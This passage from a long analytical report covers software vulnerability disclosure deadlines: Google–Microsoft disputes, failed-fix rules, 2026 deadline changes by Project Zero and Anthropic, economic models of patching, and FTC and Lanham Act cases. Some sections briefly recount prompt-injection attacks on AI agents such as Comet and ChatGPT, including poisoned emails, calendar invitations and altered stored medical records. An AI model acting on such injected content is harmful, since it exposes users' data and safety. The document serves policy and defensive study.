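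Google had recently made much the same complaint about Windows. Microsoft had fixed some flaws in Windows 10 but not yet in older versions, so an attacker could compare the versions to find the flaws that remained. Both complaints seem fair. Outsiders could check them because Chrome's code was public and Windows ran on customers' own computers.

Naked Security's *Microsoft tears into Chrome security as patching feud continues* suggests that Microsoft wanted to make a point after repeated criticism from Project Zero, and says that users of both companies' products gained from the feud. Users probably did benefit from Microsoft's complaint about Chrome's code, since Google's own researchers had less reason to publicise the problem. "Fixed" had meant that Google's engineers had corrected the program, and Microsoft drew attention to the days when the correction itself could help an attacker.

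### What an equal deadline does about bias

Google's main answer to the charge of bias is that every vendor gets the same deadline. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, said that no vendor should get preferential treatment, "including Google!" The team reports flaws in Chrome and Android through the same channel outsiders use. It also normally keeps its reports on other companies' software from the rest of Google, so that Google's services don't get a head start.

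Less than two weeks after the January 2015 clash, Google published unpatched flaws in Apple's products. This showed consistency but did little to show neutrality, since Apple is also a competitor. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers better evidence, saying that half of the flaws then listed under the team's newest policy were in Google products. The same reader argued that Google still isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors.

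A fixed deadline stops Google from quietly giving a partner an extra month or publishing early on a rival. Brave, by contrast, gave one browser maker 62 days and another 20 without saying why. Google lists the exceptions it makes, which up to July 2025 covered ten reports on five occasions, including one involving Windows. But the deadline doesn't prevent bias in which products Google chooses to examine or how hard it looks. In 2015 Microsoft could not complain that Google had treated it worse than Apple, but it could still have asked why Google was examining Windows that month and not something else.

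The same deadline is also harder for some companies to meet than for others. Betz pointed out that updating an online service differs from repairing an old platform on which tens of thousands of other companies have built their programs. A firm like Google, with many products online, may well find a short deadline easier to meet.

### When the fix fails

Before 2020, Project Zero had no consistent rule for incomplete fixes. A researcher could add the problem to the existing report or file it as a new flaw, which gave the vendor another 90 days. From January 2020, the team would tell the vendor and add the details to the existing report, without giving the vendor a new deadline. If that report was already public, the new details became public too.

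That rule soon ran into difficulty over CVE-2020-0986, a flaw in the part of Windows that handles printing for older programs. An attacker could choose the memory addresses Windows copied data from and to, and so gain more control of the computer. Microsoft's June 2020 patch replaced the addresses with offsets, which are distances from a starting point, but the attacker could choose those too. In this report's terms, the patch was a partial fix, which a researcher could confirm by examining the patched program.

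HotHardware's *Google Project Zero Discloses Privilege Escalation Flaw In Windows After Incomplete Patch* reports that Project Zero told Microsoft about the problem in September and gave it another 90 days. Maddie Stone, a member of the team, did not think an incomplete patch "deserves a new 90-day deadline", but said the policy hadn't explicitly covered this case. Google disclosed the flaw in December, before Microsoft had a second patch. Until then, people who had installed the incomplete June update had good reason to think they were safe.

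Stone's remark seems to conflict with the January rule, which did cover incomplete fixes. The likely explanation is that the rule referred to adding to an "existing report", and someone outside Project Zero had reported the original flaw. The next version, in Willis (2021), explicitly set a similar limit for variants (closely related flaws). A variant got no new deadline if Project Zero itself had reported the earlier bug. The time a vendor received therefore depended on who had found the first flaw, even though that made no difference to the people at risk.

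When a fix fails, neither always extending the deadline by 90 days nor never extending it is satisfactory. If the vendor always gets the extension, it can ship a flimsy fix on day 89 and gain three months. If it never does, a finder may publish a working attack on the day the vendor learns of it.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) chose something in between. It buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors, and it belongs to the security company Trend Micro. It normally allows 120 days. In August 2022, Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced shorter periods for flaws left by a bad patch, which ZDI has kept:

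| Flaw left by a failed patch | Time for a new fix |
|---|---|
| Critical, with attacks detected or expected soon | 30 days |
| Critical or high severity, where the first patch gives some protection and no attack is imminent | 60 days |
| All others | 90 days |

The tiers sensibly tie the deadline to danger, but somebody has to judge how much protection the first patch gives. As worded, Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* would oddly allow 90 days for a critical flaw whose patch does nothing, if no attack seems imminent, but only 60 days for one whose patch partly works. Presumably ZDI would expect attacks on a flaw with a useless patch and apply the 30-day deadline.

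ZDI gains from finding failed fixes because its parent company sells protection and may give customers filters against a flaw as soon as the vendor is told about it. Those customers can be safe while everyone else waits for a fix, though shorter deadlines reduce this advantage. In 2022, Dustin Childs of ZDI told IT Brew that 10% to 20% of the bugs ZDI bought came from faulty or incomplete patches.

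In Project Zero's figures from the same summer, Stone counted 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2022 before a patch existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. The count includes only attacks that somebody caught, and some variants are similar mistakes elsewhere in a program rather than failed fixes. Even so, it also supports giving a failed fix less time than a new flaw, because attackers can learn from the first patch where to look.

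### From 90 days to 30

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began publishing the vendor, product, report date and deadline for each flaw within about a week of reporting it, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to alert companies that build other vendors' components into their own products. In November 2026, for example, Project Zero's public register showed that Apple had received a report about its image software on 30 October and had until 28 January.

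The larger change came on 13 November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy drops the grace period, the special rule for variants, and the extra 30 days that vendors had received since 2021 for users to install a patch. The limit remains seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still allows rare exceptions to prevent widespread harm.

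Without the grace period, the January 2015 dispute would probably end the same way today, with Google publishing the flaw two days before the patch. A bypass that Google reports as a new flaw would presumably again get its own full disclosure period, though a shorter one.

Silvanovich argues for hurrying because language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping quiet after a patch protects few people. The vendors that Google consulted objected that an abrupt change would give attackers unfixed flaws, and feared that vendors unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. The gradual schedule responds to both concerns. The vendors also feared that engineers would put Google's reports ahead of more serious ones. The schedule does not address this, since a team with one public deadline and a hundred private reports will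 still deal with the public one first.

Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, mostly with its Claude models. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90 for both. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. Anthropic will also generally accept maintainers' view of how severe a flaw is, which is courteous but lets them choose between the two deadlines.

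OpenAI's June 2025 policy for flaws in other people's software, by contrast, left the timing of disclosure open-ended by default. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme with more than 20 partners in which its models look for flaws and propose patches. If the open-ended policy still applies, a vendor could receive similar reports from two AI companies but face a firm deadline from only one.

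Anthropic has not enforced its disclosure deadline very strictly so far. Earlier in 2026, VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had not published ten findings that were past its 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still held serious reports past the limit and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic was probably right not to publish them all at once, since many maintainers have few people to write fixes. But vendors may not take a deadline seriously if the finder doesn't enforce it.

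The argument for 30 days depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If the chance is 1% a day, the chance that someone else finds it is about 60% over 90 days and about 26% over 30. The shorter period is clearly better if the vendor fixes the flaw in time, but otherwise publication on day 30 exposes it to every attacker at once. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but neither company gives a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is better than 45 or 60.

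Anthropic's figures suggest that repairs lag well behind reports. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the others may have been reported recently, and over 3,000 reports had gone out without an outside check, so these figures don't show how many vendors missed a deadline. They do suggest that a strict 30-day rule could make many flaws public before they are fixed. Both companies also sell AI models that can help write patches, so they stand to gain if vendors decide they need such models.

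Anthropic's policy also generally does not apply to flaws in its own products, which come under separate rules. Forever Security says the flaw it reported in Dispatch still worked 174 days later. Google, by contrast, applies the deadline it sets for others to its own products.

### Which rules work for agents

In Google's new policy, Silvanovich acknowledges that deciding whether a bug is fixed has always been difficult, particularly for code that vendors neither ship to users nor make public. Reaching agreement with the vendor often took several exchanges. Project Zero will still check fixes and say when one fails, but the result no longer affects the disclosure date. Google's specialists have found this question hard even with ordinary software, so Brandt has little hope of settling it with Tarn by email.

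A disclosure date that doesn't depend on the fix therefore suits agents well. The early notice would also help. Comet's users went weeks or months without knowing that anyone had reported a flaw, and a line giving the product and the date would have warned them to be careful without revealing to attackers how to write the email.

Under the rules Project Zero published in 2025, if a vendor said that a report was invalid or that it wouldn't fix the flaw, the team made the details public. A similar rule would let Brandt publish a report that Tarn had closed as "informative".

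Waiting to publish a vulnerability's details after a patch makes less sense for a hosted agent, because the vendor can update everyone at once and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. The delay is still useful for products such as Claude for Chrome, where some people keep running an old version for weeks.

Google's defence of publishing unfixed flaws is much weaker for AI agents. Google says its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. But a published prompt injection can be the whole attack, as Zenity's calendar invitation would have been. If an agent's vendor misses the deadline, the finder would do better to publish what the agent can be made to do and how users can protect themselves, but withhold the text of the injection. This makes the finder's claim harder to check, so someone the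 vendor doesn't control should see the full attack.

Shorter deadlines for failed fixes also need a definition of failure. Under ZDI's tiers, Tarn would have between 30 and 90 days if Brandt's black-text email exploits the March flaw with its cause still in place, and 120 days if it exploits a new one. Vendors would always have a failed fix to deal with if every rewording of an attack counted as one, but if none did, Tarn could get another 120 days each time it added a filter. The fairest test is probably whether the new email causes the harm that Tarn said it had prevented.

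A 30-day deadline may be impossible to meet if the only fix is to retrain the model. Retraining can change how the agent behaves on unrelated tasks, so the vendor has to test the whole product again, which isn't practical for every report. But vendors usually don't need to retrain. In Chrome's own agent, as Google describes it, ordinary code restricts the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, and Google can tighten such a rule without changing the model. OpenAI removed the dangerous part of a ChatGPT link in four days. A vendor can also switch off a feature until the new model is ready, so the deadline could apply to stopping the harm and leave retraining for later.

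That doesn't work when the answer itself is harmful, as when Radware altered a stored medical history and ChatGPT gave bad advice. The vendor could switch off memory, but an agent that reads a patient's file has to use what the file contains. Anthropic already makes an exception for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, and agrees a timetable with the vendor. A similar exception would suit these cases if the finder publishes the agreed date and users learn in the meantime which answers they shouldn't rely on.

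## What economics says about deadlines and interested finders

Google and Microsoft argued about deadlines mostly from experience. Economists have studied deadlines with models and data since the early 2000s. They have worked for longer on the related problem of how far to believe people who profit from what they tell you. Almost none of this work concerns AI agents, but much of it applies to Tarn and Brandt.

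### Why a vendor patches late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public-spirited body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. A fast patch costs the vendor more, while a slow one exposes users for longer. The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, for instance when customers leave, so it typically patches later than is best for society.

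As an invented example, suppose that patching by day t costs the vendor 8,100/t, that users lose 1 per day until then, and that the vendor bears a share s of their losses. The total cost to society is 8,100/t + t, which is lowest on day 90. The vendor's own cost is 8,100/t + st, which is lowest on day √(8,100/s). If the vendor bears a quarter of the losses, its cost is lowest on day 180.

On day 90, waiting one more day saves the vendor about 1 in patching costs but causes users a loss of 1, so society gains nothing from further delay. The vendor bears only 0.25 of that loss, so it keeps waiting until another day saves it only 0.25.

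A deadline works as a threat to publish. Once the finder publishes, attackers know about the flaw and users lose more each day, so the vendor's share of the losses grows too. This vendor will patch by day 90 only if publication would raise the losses to at least 4 per day.

| Deadline | Daily losses after publication | Patch arrives | Patching cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
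| None | – | Day 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| Day 90 | 4 | Day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Day 90 | 2 | Day 127 | 63.6 | 164.6 | 228.2 |
| Day 30 | 4 | Day 90 | 90 | 270 | 360 |

In the third row, the deadline leaves society slightly worse off than no deadline would. The vendor patches 53 days sooner, but attackers have the details for the last 37 days before the patch. The 30-day deadline is much worse because the vendor misses it by two months.

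Thirty days would be the best deadline for society if patching became nine times cheaper, if daily losses before publication rose ninefold, or if patching costs fell to a third while losses tripled. Google and Anthropic are in effect betting that AI has changed both costs and losses enough to justify 30 days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, Kevin Jones, head of information security at Bayer, says IT vendors now put the average time to exploit a flaw at hours, down from days. If so, the threat of publication puts more pressure on vendors than it used to, and users suffer more when a vendor still misses the deadline.

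The threat also works only if the finder is free to publish. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a model of how bug bounty programmes benefit vendors, treats public disclosure outside a programme as a cost to the vendor and programmes as a way to bring reports inside. That protects users from premature publication. But a programme that can keep a report private indefinitely also removes the vendor's reason to hurry, and in the invented example the patch would slip back to day 180.

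Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves before a patch arrives, as Tarn's customers could by disconnecting their email. When some users can do this, the public body has more leverage and sets a shorter deadline. But their ability to protect themselves can also hurt the users who can't. If half the users in the example could avoid all losses by switching the feature off, and there were no deadline, the vendor would have less reason to hurry and would patch on about day 255. Everyone else would be exposed for 75 more days. So early warnings about an agent are sensible, but they probably need a deadline too.

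Attackers learn about flaws from patches as well as from finders. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor whose update reveals the flaw to attackers, while users decide whether installing it is worth the effort. In that model, revealing the flaw can be the best policy only if attackers could search for unknown flaws with little effort anyway. This objection to revealing flaws matters less for a hosted agent, because attackers have no patch to study.

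### A weak patch can meet the deadline

The analysis so far assumes that the vendor chooses only when to release a fix. When a fix is disputed, the vendor has also chosen its quality, and a deadline does little to improve quality if nobody can check it.

Suppose Tarn could ship a partial fix, such as a filter that catches Brandt's first email, for a tenth of the price of a sound one. The partial fix would save Tarn 40.5 on day 180, 81 on day 90, and 243 on day 30, so a shorter deadline makes it more tempting. Even engineers acting in good faith may persuade themselves that the filter is good enough when they are short of time.

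Suppose a tester rechecks the patch and catches a weak one with probability q, after which Tarn has to pay 90 for the sound one. Ignoring Tarn's share of any later losses, which would be small if customers couldn't trace the thefts to the agent, the weak patch on day 90 costs Tarn 9 + 90q on average, against 90 for the sound patch at once. The weak patch is still cheaper unless q exceeds 90%. If getting caught costs Tarn a further 90, in lost sales or embarrassment, that threshold falls to 45%. Retests therefore deter weak patches much better when failing one has a consequence beyond having to try again. ZDI's shorter deadlines for failed fixes add a small consequence of this kind.

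Arora and colleagues extended their model to let the vendor choose the quality of the patch, and found that a longer secret period does not always produce a better one. In the extended model, more users install a patch if it is better, which gives the vendor a reason to care about quality. The vendor of a hosted agent lacks this incentive. Tarn's customers don't decide whether to install a patch, and even if they did, they couldn't tell a good one from a bad one.

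### Evidence that publicity speeds up patches

The best-known estimate comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from 2000 to 2003 from CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, and SecurityFocus, a security site. On any given day, vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a publicly known flaw as a private one. If the daily chance were 1% for private flaws, half of them would have a patch after about 69 days. For public flaws, at 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

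Vendors also responded faster when CERT disclosed the flaw. This gives some support for involving a neutral body, though CERT may have picked flaws that vendors would have taken seriously anyway. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations do or don't install patches, still relies on this early research for both findings.

The main result is less secure than its long history of citation suggests. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data the researchers had made available. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that finders tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer, which would support the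 original finding but with a smaller effect.

But the post's interpretation of its model appears to be backwards. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, and the 2010 study also found that those got patches sooner. The post's overall figure for private disclosure is positive too. If the post describes the variable correctly, privately disclosed flaws got patches faster even after the adjustments.

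The reanalysis is a reason not to build a policy on the factor of two and a half, but it doesn't overturn the published estimate. It explains little of the variation between flaws, its author averaged the effects roughly, and Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second set of data.

The older study's age is probably a bigger problem. In about two-thirds of the cases from 2000 to 2003, the public learned of the flaw at once. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that in 78% of more recent cases, the vendor fixed the flaw before disclosing it, on average 17 days before. The older study therefore measured the effect of immediate disclosure, which now happens much less often. It also compared public flaws with private ones, whereas Tarn's engineers would be responding to a date on which a private flaw will become public.

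Publicity doesn't always bring a quick repair, either. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,396 reports about flaws in Python packages. Developers dealt with 41% of them only after publication, with a median delay of two months. Many open-source packages depend on volunteers, who have no customers to lose and may not have the time.

Someone ought to repeat the 2010 study, but the public records don't allow it for the flaws that matter most, the ones attackers have used. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) gathered 3,756 CVE identifiers with a dated sign that attackers had used the flaw. Only 590 also had a date for a patch, and none had the date when someone first told the vendor, so nobody can calculate how long the vendors took. Project Zero's register does include that date. Most vendors that missed its 90-day limit finished within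 the two-week grace period, which suggests that a fixed deadline does make vendors work faster. But the register covers only the reports of one unusually persistent team. Adding the report date to every CVE record would probably help this debate more than another economic model would.

### Competition and share prices

Pressure from other vendors may also speed up patching. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. Vendors patched faster when a direct rival had the same flaw, and also when the other affected companies were in different markets. The second effect makes sense because the first company to patch reveals the flaw in the other companies' products.

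An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that the threat of another vendor patching first brought a patch forward by about 24 days, and that customers' ability to compare rivals brought it forward by 52 days. A product with 10% higher sales got its patch about two and a half days sooner.

These data also come from 2000 to 2003, as Jo (2017) points out in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*. More recent evidence suggests that some vendors do not patch quickly even after another vendor has. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws whose CVE identifier came from a CNA other than the affected product's own. When such a flaw affected several CNAs' products, the median gap between the first patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year.

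Jo models the market for web browsers, the closest product to Comet that economists have studied. Companies give browsers away and earn money from users' searches, so they compete on quality. In the model, each firm's investment in security is proportional to √((n − 1)/n²), where n is the number of firms. This expression equals 0.5 with two firms and 0.3 with ten, so a firm with nine rivals invests 40% less than a firm with one. With more rivals, each firm can win fewer users by being safer, because the total number of users is fixed. A monopolist in this model invests nothing, because its users have nowhere else to go.

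Jo then tested the idea on 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016. Vendors patched faster in more concentrated markets, but the benefit shrank when one firm became too dominant. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018. This pattern seems to conflict with the simple view that more competition means faster patches, though the studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues counted the companies that shared a flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated a single market was.

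Both explanations depend on customers being able to tell which product is safer. In Jo's model, users move towards the browser with better security, except for a loyal group who never switch. But someone choosing between Comet and ChatGPT Atlas in 2025 had little to compare beyond the vendors' announcements and a few alarming articles, so a vendor could attract as many users by sounding secure as by improving its security.

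Investors have the same difficulty. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) covers 147 announcements from 1999 to 2004. The vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average, and by more if the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.6% fall is a loss of $600 million in market value.

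The price responded to the announcement of the flaw, so the fall gives vendors less reason to fix flaws than it seems to. A vendor could avoid the fall by keeping the flaw quiet, or soften it by having a patch ready, even a bad one. Nothing in the result suggests that investors could tell a good patch from a bad one on the day. The figures are also more than twenty years old. Investors may have become used to news of flaws since then, or may worry more about companies whose main product is an agent. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for AI vendors.

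### Repairs that buyers can't judge

Economists call products like Tarn's fix credence goods, meaning that the buyer may not be able to judge their quality even after using them. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). By contrast, a buyer can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. Car repair is a standard example of a credence good, since a driver whose car runs well still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

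Customers learn very little from experience about whether a fix worked. If nobody steals a passport from Tarn's customers in the year after the fix, the fix may have worked, or no attacker may have tried. A customer whose passport is stolen may never connect the theft with a request to summarise some email.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed what keeps sellers of such goods honest in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). A seller who is liable for an inadequate repair has a reason not to skimp. A buyer who can see which repair the seller made can at least refuse to pay for one the seller didn't make. Customers of Claude for Chrome had something like the second protection, because journalists could read the extension's code. ChatGPT's customers had no equivalent for its connectors.

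Brandt's employer sells a credence good as well. A company that buys its filter and suffers no theft can't tell whether the filter prevented one. Brandt's finding may persuade customers to stop relying on one product they can't judge and buy another.

A retest partly solves this problem for customers. Brandt may be able to prove that the fix failed with a single successful attack, while Tarn can only accumulate reassuring evidence, because no number of failed attacks proves that the fix works. This difference matters for the theory of whom to believe.

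### When opponents bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examines when a decision-maker who relies on biased sources will still reach the decision that full information would support. In the model, the sources can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

Even one biased source can then be enough. Suppose an outside tester gives Tarn a report that puts the attack success rate at 1%, 5% or 20%, and Tarn can hide the report but not alter it. If Tarn publishes nothing, a shrewd customer assumes the rate is 20%. Tarn would therefore publish a 1% or 5% result, because silence would make its product look worse than it is. It would hide only a 20% result, so the customer's assumption is correct.

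This requires customers to know that Tarn has a report, understand what Tarn wants, and assume the worst when Tarn stays silent. Perplexity had an audit of Comet from Trail of Bits before launch, but for ten months the public didn't know the audit existed, so it couldn't infer anything from Perplexity's silence.

Competition between sources can make up for a less careful customer, provided that whenever the customer is about to make a mistake, somebody prefers the right decision and can prove the missing fact. Brandt's employer gains by showing customers the attack if they trust a broken fix, and Tarn gains by showing them its tests if they distrust a sound one. Neither has to be impartial, and it helps if their interests conflict more strongly, because then there are fewer facts that both would rather hide. On this view, Brave's interest in Comet's flaws was useful to Comet's users, as long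 as they could check what Brave found.

That last condition often fails for AI agents. It failed for Perplexity's claim of a fix and for Brave's later update. When two parties with opposite interests make claims nobody can verify, each tends to say whatever suits it, so a listener who knows this learns very little from either.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers again, suppose half of all fixes fail. A careful finder reports failure for 90% of the bad fixes and, by mistake, for 10% of the good ones, so its reports of failure are right 90% of the time. Now suppose the finder gains so much from raising alarm that it reports failure for 60% of the good fixes too. Its reports of failure are now right only 60% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% chance of failure the customer knew about before any report. An attack that the customer, or somebody the customer trusts, can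 rerun on the same version of the agent would settle whether the fix failed, whatever the finder's motives.

The condition can also fail in other ways. Tarn can't fully prove that a sound fix is sound, so customers may still distrust the fix after seeing all of Tarn's evidence. Sometimes nobody wants the fact to come out. A finder who has collected a bounty may lose future income by breaking the programme's rules, and the vendor prefers a closed report, so the two are no longer really opponents. A finder may also have a good reason to withhold an attack that still works, so silence could mean either that the finder is protecting users or that the evidence is weak.

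### Testers who take sides

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already have the facts. But someone first has to spend time and money looking for them, and Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that partisans can do this better than a neutral investigator.

In their model, a decision-maker chooses between two opposed causes and the status quo. Evidence for only one side leads to a decision for that side. If there is evidence for both, it cancels out and the status quo stays, as it does when nothing is found. The decision-maker can't see how hard anyone searched and can tie pay only to the decision. A neutral investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence on the other, since finding it would restore the status quo and lose the investigator the reward.

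Suppose each search costs $3,000 and finds evidence a quarter of the time. Two advocates search, and each has an 18.75% chance of winning, which requires finding evidence when the other doesn't. A prize of $16,000 is just enough to make each advocate search, and the decision-maker pays $6,000 in total on average. To make one neutral investigator do both searches, the prize has to rise to $24,000, which raises the average payment to $9,000. If each search succeeded half the time, no prize would be large enough to make the neutral investigator do the second one.

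This fits the record fairly well. Manifold compared Anthropic's code across eight releases, and Zenity tried different ways of writing a file's address after Perplexity had announced a fix. A neutral tester on a flat fee might not have done this extra work.

Dewatripont and Tirole recognised that advocates may also conceal evidence that hurts their cause. This is a serious drawback when the dispute is about an AI agent, since a finder can publish only the successful attacks and a vendor only the tests in which attacks failed. Customers may then have no idea of the risk, even though both reports are accurate.

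The assumption about pay also holds less well here than in a courtroom. Software testing leaves a record, so a customer can pay a neutral tester for 300 logged attempts, whatever the results. The logs don't show how inventive the attacks were, so there is still some reason to use partisans. A bonus for each new kind of successful attack would give the tester some of the missing motive without rewarding a particular verdict.

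### When alarm pays before anyone checks

In both theories, a party profits by changing a decision, and the decision-maker looks at the evidence first. A security firm can profit before the decision-maker has looked, because a frightening headline brings in enquiries the same week. The firm keeps any customers it gains this way even if a retest months later favours the vendor.

Finders can also profit from share prices. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reported on research by Anthony Bettini of the security firm McAfee, who found that Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on the days it released patches. The falls were small and brief, but Bettini thought a shrewd person could make money by influencing how and when flaws became public. Someone who has bet on a fall can profit even if investors believe a report of a flaw for only a few hours.

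Reputation limits this. Suppose a finder gains G from a false alarm but loses R in trust if someone exposes it, which happens with probability e. The finder benefits on average if G is greater than e × R. A firm that publishes every month has a lot of trust to lose, so R is large. But e can be very small for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, because by the time anyone else tries the attack, the vendor may have changed the model or switched off the feature, as Perplexity did after SquareX's report.

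The same inequality applies to a vendor that announces a fix it hasn't tested properly. Its gain G comes from reassuring customers, and its risk of exposure is just as small. Keeping a frozen copy of the disputed version would raise e for both vendor and finder, so a vendor confident in its fix, or a finder confident in its attack, should welcome one.

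## Regulators and courts: when a claim of security is tested in law

A vendor or finder that makes a false claim about a fix may face legal action as well as lose trust. Regulators can act against companies that mislead their customers, and competitors can sue over false advertising. Neither route appears to have produced a ruling on a disputed fix to an AI agent, but two American cases over ordinary software are close parallels. The European Union has also begun to require manufacturers to report how they repair certain flaws.

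### Oracle: an update that left the old flaws behind

Java is software that lets a computer run certain programs, including many browser games and online calculators in the early 2010s. Oracle had owned it since 2010, and more than 850 million personal computers had the consumer version. When Oracle released an update, users saw a prompt and then a series of installation screens. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, quoted the screens in a notice titled *Oracle Corporation; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2015). On them, Oracle promised "safe and secure access to the world of amazing Java content" and the latest security improvements.

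The update removed only the most recent old version, so someone with three would still have two, and it never removed the very oldest releases. Attackers studied each update to learn what had been wrong with earlier versions, then set up web pages that attacked computers still holding them. Some attackers recorded keystrokes to steal passwords to bank and PayPal accounts. Oracle had fixed these flaws in the new version, but users who had installed it could still be attacked through the old ones.

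In December 2015 the FTC charged Oracle with deception. Under a standard dating from 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide (FTC, 2016). The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. The FTC's case was that Oracle failed to tell users that old versions of its software remained on their computers, which they could have deleted had they known.

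The FTC had unusually good evidence. According to its 2015 account (FTC, 2015), Oracle's internal documents from 2011 described the update mechanism as "not aggressive enough or simply not working", but Oracle didn't change it until August 2014. Oracle did have a web page warning people about old versions, but in a post for businesses the FTC gave it little weight, because few consumers read such pages and this one didn't explain that updates left old versions in place. AI agent vendors who put their warnings in the documentation, as Anthropic did after Guan's report, should probably not count on those warnings to correct a more reassuring announcement.

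The FTC didn't need a laboratory to establish this, because anyone with old copies of Java could run the update, see which ones remained, and get the same result every time.

Oracle settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC issued its final order, *In the Matter of Oracle Corporation*, on 28 March 2016 and imposed no fine. The order bars Oracle from misrepresenting what an update does for security. Oracle also had to show users which old versions they had, explain the risk, provide a free removal tool for three years, and ask antivirus companies to publish a notice. The order lasts until at least 2036, and each breach could cost Oracle up to $16,000 at the rate the FTC gave in 2015.

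The charges came 16 months after Oracle changed the update and about four years after the internal documents. That was too late for anyone whose password was stolen in 2012, though the notices may have helped people who still had old versions in 2016.

Tarn would be in a similar position if it told customers that their inboxes were secure while holding Brandt's log of three successes in ten attempts. Like Oracle's internal documents, Brandt's report would show what Tarn knew. The case would be weaker if Tarn had announced only that it had blocked the reported email, though the FTC could still argue that customers would take this to mean more. The confirmation box would help Tarn if it keeps passports from being sent out, because customers may then not have been misled about anything that would change their decisions.

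The Oracle case has limits as a precedent. Because Oracle settled, no judge tested the FTC's argument. The FTC also chooses its cases, so Brandt could send it a complaint but couldn't make it act.

### Enigma and Malwarebytes: when a label is a fact

Finders can face legal action too, especially if they compete with the vendor. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell software that removes malware. In October 2016 Malwarebytes tightened its criteria, and its software began to quarantine two Enigma programs that it had previously left alone, labelling them "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma sued two days later.

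Enigma alleged this was retaliation for its lawsuit against a review site that earned commissions from Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes said Enigma's programs were scareware, which uses harmless files to convince people that something is wrong with their computers. In December Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software, and Malwarebytes began blocking Enigma's websites as "malicious".

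Enigma relied mainly on the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over false statements of fact in advertising, but not over opinions. In 2021 a trial judge dismissed the case because he considered the labels opinions. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). The majority held that "malicious" and "threat" could be statements of fact when a security company applies them to software, because evidence can show whether a program is malware. It considered "potentially unwanted" too vague to be a statement of fact. The court did not decide whether the labels were false, because at that stage it had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true.

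To win, Enigma would have to prove that Malwarebytes made a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement, and that the statement tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, was likely to influence purchases, entered interstate commerce, and harmed or was likely to harm Enigma.

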